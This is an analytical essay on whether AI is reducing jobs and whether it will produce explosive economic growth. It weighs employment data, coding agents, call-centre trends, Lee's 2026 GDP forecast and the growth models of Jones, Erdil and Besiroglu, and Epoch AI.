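Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. In a separate comparison of the most and least exposed occupations, the gap for young workers is 17.9 percentage points, and adjusting for interest rates reduces it only to 17.8. The gap also kept growing after rates began to fall. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss the effect of higher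 rates on software startups.

*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) reports that the decline becomes significant only in 2024, after controlling for whatever is happening at each firm. It concedes that other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. A later start makes AI a more plausible cause, since the models of 2022 couldn't do much of a junior programmer's job.

Another explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. The results barely change when the economists leave out computer occupations, and the gap is only slightly smaller without technology firms. They also looked back to 2018 and found that exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020, then lost about 30, more than twice what the end of a temporary boom would explain.

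Remote work may have hurt beginners too, because they learn less when their colleagues are at home. Adjusting for remote work reduces the gap to about 15 points.

Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, and controlling for education makes a bigger difference, halving the gap to about 9 points. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would have nothing to do with AI. Or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case controlling for education hides part of AI's effect. The economists can't distinguish between these possibilities with the payroll data.

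The gap is also much smaller in a large national survey. By 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen about 2 points behind their employment in the least exposed, and the true difference could have been zero. The comparable gap in the ADP data was 13 points, but ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early warning signs and don't claim to have measured AI's effect. That caution seems right. AI is probably reducing the hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody can yet say whether it accounts for most of the 19%.

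### What programmers still do

By February 2026, programmers were widely using coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise software over many steps. That month Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced more than 4,000 layoffs and attributed them to AI. In an essay that went viral the same month, Matt Shumer wrote that he could describe a program in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and return to find it finished.

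For *Sorry skeptics, AI really is changing the programming profession* (Lee, 2026), Lee interviewed more than a dozen programmers and managers, who persuaded him that Shumer was exaggerating. Agents didn't reliably turn one request into software that a company could release, so people still had to decide on the overall design, write detailed instructions and check the code. Jim Muller, a former Google manager, compared one popular agent to "a particularly reckless and nutty junior-level engineer", but said it had made him dramatically more productive.

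A manager who oversees 20 programmers at a non-profit organisation estimated that agents had helped them more than double the number of updates (pull requests) they submitted each month. An update can be anything from a corrected typo to a new payment system, and a programmer can split one change into five, so the increase doesn't measure how much additional useful software the team produced.

Such counts can be misleading. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes a larger study of 100,000 developers, in which agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%. Even releases are an imperfect measure, since some matter far more than others.

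Lee recommended an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as a "much-needed corrective" to fears of large-scale layoffs. They divide software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something that a person will answer for. AI has greatly sped up the writing, but studies suggest that developers spent only 9% to 61% of their time on it before AI agents arrived. If writing took 40% of a programmer's week and AI made it instant, the programmer could do at most 1.67 times as much work, because the other 60% would take as long as before.

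The two also looked into layoffs that companies had attributed to AI. Block's workforce had more than tripled during the pandemic, and the company was under severe financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs after an activist investor demanded savings. New York State asks companies to declare whether automation or AI contributed to a mass layoff, and by late May 2026 only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 workers out of roughly 25,000. Companies may have reasons not to say yes, but they seem willing to mention AI to investors.

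None of this contradicts the Stanford findings. Narayanan and Kapoor say that layoffs are the wrong place to look, because AI mainly slows hiring. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of software jobs is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. If that continued for ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer jobs than otherwise, even if the total never fell. More encouragingly, SIEPR notes that advertisements for software developers have recently grown faster than those for other jobs.

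Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Lee and predict that the situation will stay much the same as AI improves. They expect people to move to higher-level decisions whenever machines take over the lower-level ones, and they compare the future engineer to a crane operator who supervises a powerful machine. That comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because a construction site needs someone responsible for the crane but far fewer people than it would need to carry the same loads by hand. Their optimism therefore depends on customers wanting vastly more software, as they always have so far.

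### How fast is fast?

In 2023 Lee thought it very possible that AI would start to automate other office jobs within five to ten years, and he stressed the word "start". He expected the early software to be poor enough to leave plenty for people to do. Less than three years later, programmers were handing much of their coding to AI agents.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader idea of how quickly the software is improving. It tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, half of which had taken a person more than 11.5 hours. The agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November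 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

An increase from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is very fast, but it doesn't mean AI could replace 41% of remote workers. The index leaves out physical work, work that involves dealing with people, and some purely digital work, such as programming the servers behind a website. Each project also starts with a finished set of instructions and ends with an expert inspecting the result, so the index mostly tests what Narayanan and Kapoor would call the middle of the job. A client who used the best agent would still get unacceptable work more often than not, and would need someone who could recognize it.

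Call centres are a better place to look for actual job losses, because their workers deal with customers by phone and text, which chatbots can now do too. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) puts the number of workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such falls between 2009 and then, and the latest fall was the steepest.

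That works out at about 2% a year, slower than the decline in bank tellers since 2010. The rate may change, but if it holds at 2%, call centres would take more than 30 years to lose half their workers, which is the pace Lee had in mind.

The figures also do not prove that AI caused the decline. It began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, but companies also move call centres abroad, and AI may encourage this. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. The Philippine industry association says that its call centres and similar businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, as The Straits Times reported in November 2026.

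Revelio Labs also found that when call-centre workers in middle-income countries change occupation, only about 11% move into the better-paid fields that are still growing, such as technical support and software. Half end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money, and many of those jobs are also exposed to AI.

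## Why Lee doubts explosive growth

So far AI has changed particular occupations without visibly changing overall economic growth. Some economists and AI researchers expect explosive growth once AI can do most of what people do. Lee expects AI to keep improving quickly, but he thinks the economy will take much longer to show the full effect.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review the arguments on both sides. They apply the 30% threshold to world output and measure from its previous peak, so a recovery from a disaster doesn't count. Their main argument runs like this:

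1. AI becomes able to do nearly all the work that people do, including research.
2. Companies can build more computers and run more copies of the AI, whereas nobody can quickly produce more adults.
3. The extra AI workers produce more goods and more new ideas.
4. New ideas raise productivity everywhere, because any number of firms can use the same idea.
5. The economy can then afford even more computers, and each round of growth is faster than the last.

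Step 5 could fail, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Let β be the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1% more machines and AI workers. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. Growth keeps accelerating if

β + r > 1

An estimate from US data puts r at about 0.32, so β has to exceed 0.68 for r + β to exceed 1. Doubling the machines and AI workers would then have to raise output by at least 60%. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, β is only about 0.3 today because machines need people to work with them, so the sum is well short of 1. If AI could replace those people, β could be close to 1.

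They also calculate that growth could pass 30% a year without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap. They estimate that hardware with the computing power of a human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, a country would need to invest about 20% of its income, which is normal in the West. But this assumes that the software uses its hardware as efficiently as a brain does.

After weighing nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. *AI 2027* has a much shorter timetable. As Lee describes its scenario, GDP is "ballooning" by the 2027 holiday season. One of its forecasters suggested growth of 50% a year for later, which would double an economy in about 20 months. *AI 2027* could be completely wrong about this decade without affecting Erdil and Besiroglu's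 argument about this century.

### Lee's forecast for 2026

Lee rejected the short timetable within a month of its publication. In *Three great articles on the modest pace of AI progress*, Lee (2025) told readers there would be no fast takeoff in 2027. A fast takeoff is a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and transforms the world within a few years or less. He found the predictions unconvincing, but recommended three articles by other people instead of writing a full analysis himself.

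In December 2025 Lee made part of the disagreement testable by predicting, with 90% confidence, that US real GDP in the third quarter of 2026 would be no more than 3.5% higher than a year earlier. He reasoned that if a takeoff were coming in 2027, growth should already be above normal by the end of 2026. He set his limit just above the normal range of 1.4% to 3.4%.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at an annualised 4.3%. Output rose about 1.06% from the second quarter to the third, and a full year at that pace would produce growth of 4.3%. The annualised figure can seem to contradict Lee if it is read as growth within the quarter.

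Lee's forecast covers four quarters. Growth was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. It was 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), and 2.2% in the second. These are all annualised rates, so the growth over the year is

(1.002 × 1.021 × 1.022 × 1.043)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 2.2%

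Lee was right by a wide margin. The first-quarter figure dates from August and the bureau may have revised it since, but only a revision to above 7% would change the result. Growth of 2.2% is also similar to earlier growth, which stayed between 2.0% and 2.7% year on year from early 2025 to early 2026, according to FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026).

The forecast proves little about explosive growth, though. *AI 2027* contains no specific growth forecast for 2026, and someone who had never heard of AI would have agreed with Lee. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* points out that after 2004, US growth didn't exceed 3.5% again until 2021. It does so in a critique of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had expected technology to transform growth much sooner.

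If a believer in a late-2027 takeoff had given Lee's outcome a probability of, say, 80%, the result would favour Lee, who gave it 90%, by only 9 to 8. That shouldn't change many minds. A similar forecast for 2028 would be a much better test.

The result is better evidence that AI can improve a great deal without quickly affecting growth. Over roughly the same period, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold. Lee had predicted that combination, although the economy may simply be responding late.

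### An AI boom without a growth explosion

Two other forecasts in the same article show that Lee expected AI investment and revenue to grow quickly. He gave a 75% chance that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle would together invest more than $500 billion in 2026, up from $241 billion in 2024 and more than $400 billion in 2025. He also gave an 80% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would reach their revenue goals of $30 billion and $15 billion. To do so, OpenAI would have to more than double its revenue and Anthropic would have to triple its revenue.

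Totals for the year won't be available until 2027. The investment forecast looks likely to be right, since the Richmond Fed reports that big technology companies are expected to spend at least $650 billion on AI in 2026. However, its examples of these companies include Apple and Alibaba, which aren't on Lee's list.

Only the increase in this investment from one year to the next adds to growth. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so an extra $100 billion of investment is about a third of 1%. That fits Lee's expectation that data centres would add a fraction of one percent. An extra $250 billion would be about 0.8%, but companies spend much of the money on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American output. The economist James Hamilton makes this point in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), describing AI investment as booming but its net contribution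 to GDP as more modest.

The third quarter was stronger than Lee's reasoning would suggest. The bureau first estimated growth at 3.4%, and Brown attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment, fuelled partly by AI. But one strong quarter doesn't establish a trend, since growth also reached 4% in the spring of 2025 and had fallen to 0.2% by the end of that year. Building a data centre also adds to GDP whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive, while explosive growth would have to come from what the AI produces.

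The boom also complicates Lee's argument about jobs, which relies on low inflation to let the Federal Reserve cut interest rates. Inflation was 3.8% in October, and Brown writes that the economy's strength could give the Fed more room to raise rates.

### Jones on bottlenecks

Economists who doubt explosive growth usually point to bottlenecks, meaning steps that AI does not speed up and that therefore limit overall output. Charles Jones of Stanford University has modeled how much they might matter. Jones's model quantifies an idea that Lee illustrates with plumbers and baristas.

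In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and notes that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers do certain calculations very fast, but a person still has to decide which ones to do.

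His most striking result is that GDP would rise by only 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, reports the figure. The formula behind this kind of calculation appears in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*:

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

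Here s is the automated tasks' share of the economy's costs, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. A house, for example, needs both drawings and bricklaying. If σ is 0, the two are needed in fixed proportions, and free drawings produce no extra houses. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited drawings could make up for any shortage of bricklayers, which is absurd for houses. Jones sets σ at 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor, who disagrees with him in the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). With s at 0.5, the formula gives 2^0.25, or 1.19.

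The assumption that AI does every cognitive task in unlimited quantities is very generous, but the others are strict. They hold the rest of the economy's output fixed, so displaced analysts don't become builders, and AI's unlimited thinking doesn't lead to better robots. The 19% is also a one-time gain, not a growth rate. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year, which would nearly double normal growth but fall far short of 30%.

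The answer also depends heavily on σ. Replacing the same half of the economy would double GDP if σ were 0.5 and multiply it by eight if σ were 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti relax the strict assumptions in a fuller model, where automation speeds up research and research brings more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than under steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and explodes around 2060. In a talk, Jones summed this up as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!"

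Long-run growth depends on whether any bottleneck is permanent. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, unlimited automation of the other 95% would make the economy about 3.6 times as large. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping a dementia patient through a confused night, are similar to those in Lee's essays.

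Jones only partly agrees with Lee, however. Growth of 6% in 2030 would be far outside the range Lee considers normal. Jones also believes AI will change the world much more in 30 years than the internet did, while Lee uses the internet as his model for AI.

The blogger Bayesian Investor objects that Jones bases his pace of automation on a century of history, in which machines took over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. At that pace, automating half of the remaining tasks takes about 35 years. Past machines each did a few things, but the blogger thinks a general-purpose AI could take over tasks much faster, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. AI's ability to be that general outside the office depends largely on robots, few of which do useful work yet.

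### Epoch AI's reply

The research group Epoch AI has built a model, GATE, that includes bottlenecks and still produces explosive growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that annual growth in GATE can exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks, and that it passes 30% when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them.

They thought this was too fast to be plausible, so they added three factors that slow growth. AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research and therefore invest less. Investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do. Workers who lose their tasks can't move to other tasks. With all three factors, growth is still 12% a year, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak, when AI has automated 40% of tasks. Growth becomes explosive near full automation.

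The gap between this and Jones's 19% comes partly from the value of σ. GATE's standard setting for bottlenecks is equivalent to a σ of about 0.61, which in Jones's formula would mean that replacing half of the economy's inputs nearly triples GDP. But Potlogea and Ho say that much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration, so σ can't explain the whole gap. GATE also lets investors keep adding AI workers, whereas Jones's simple calculation holds everything else constant.

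Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE doesn't explicitly include the time businesses take to adopt a technology, or the robots needed for manual work. Those are two of Lee's main reasons for expecting gradual change. The model also leaves out some things that would make growth faster, such as AI that rapidly improves its own software.

GATE's short-term results are also a reason for caution. In its standard version, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 60 times what Lee's five companies spent on everything. Potlogea and Ho recommend the model for broad lessons, not precise predictions, and they criticise anyone who is nearly certain either way about explosive growth this century. GATE is a good argument against ruling out explosive growth, but it doesn't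 help much in predicting when to expect it, and Lee's published forecasts are mostly about timing.

### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the low forecasts arise mainly because economists take bottlenecks much more seriously than AI optimists do, rather than because they think AI will stop improving.

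A large survey supports Coey. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, compares the forecasts of economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers worked on the survey, says it ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

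In every group, including the AI specialists, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run, so 2.5% would be a real improvement, but it is well within Lee's normal range and far from explosive growth.

The survey also included a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Experts expected growth of around 4% in that scenario. Most of their disagreement about the economic effects came from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it came from different views of how fast AI would improve.

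That suggests the dispute is mainly about economics, but the two questions are hard to separate. The scenario has AI surpassing people at *many* tasks, while Erdil and Besiroglu's argument requires AI that can do nearly all of them. An economist who forecasts 4% growth may be assuming that people will still have to do the wiring and the nursing, while an AI researcher who forecasts 30% may be assuming that robots will do both. In that case, they disagree about what robots will be able to do rather than about economics.

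In the same scenario, however, experts expected the share of adults who are working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Some of the people who left work might do so by choice because they had become richer, which wouldn't be mass unemployment. But Lee could be right about growth and still be wrong about jobs, because moderate growth doesn't guarantee that everyone who wants a job will have one.
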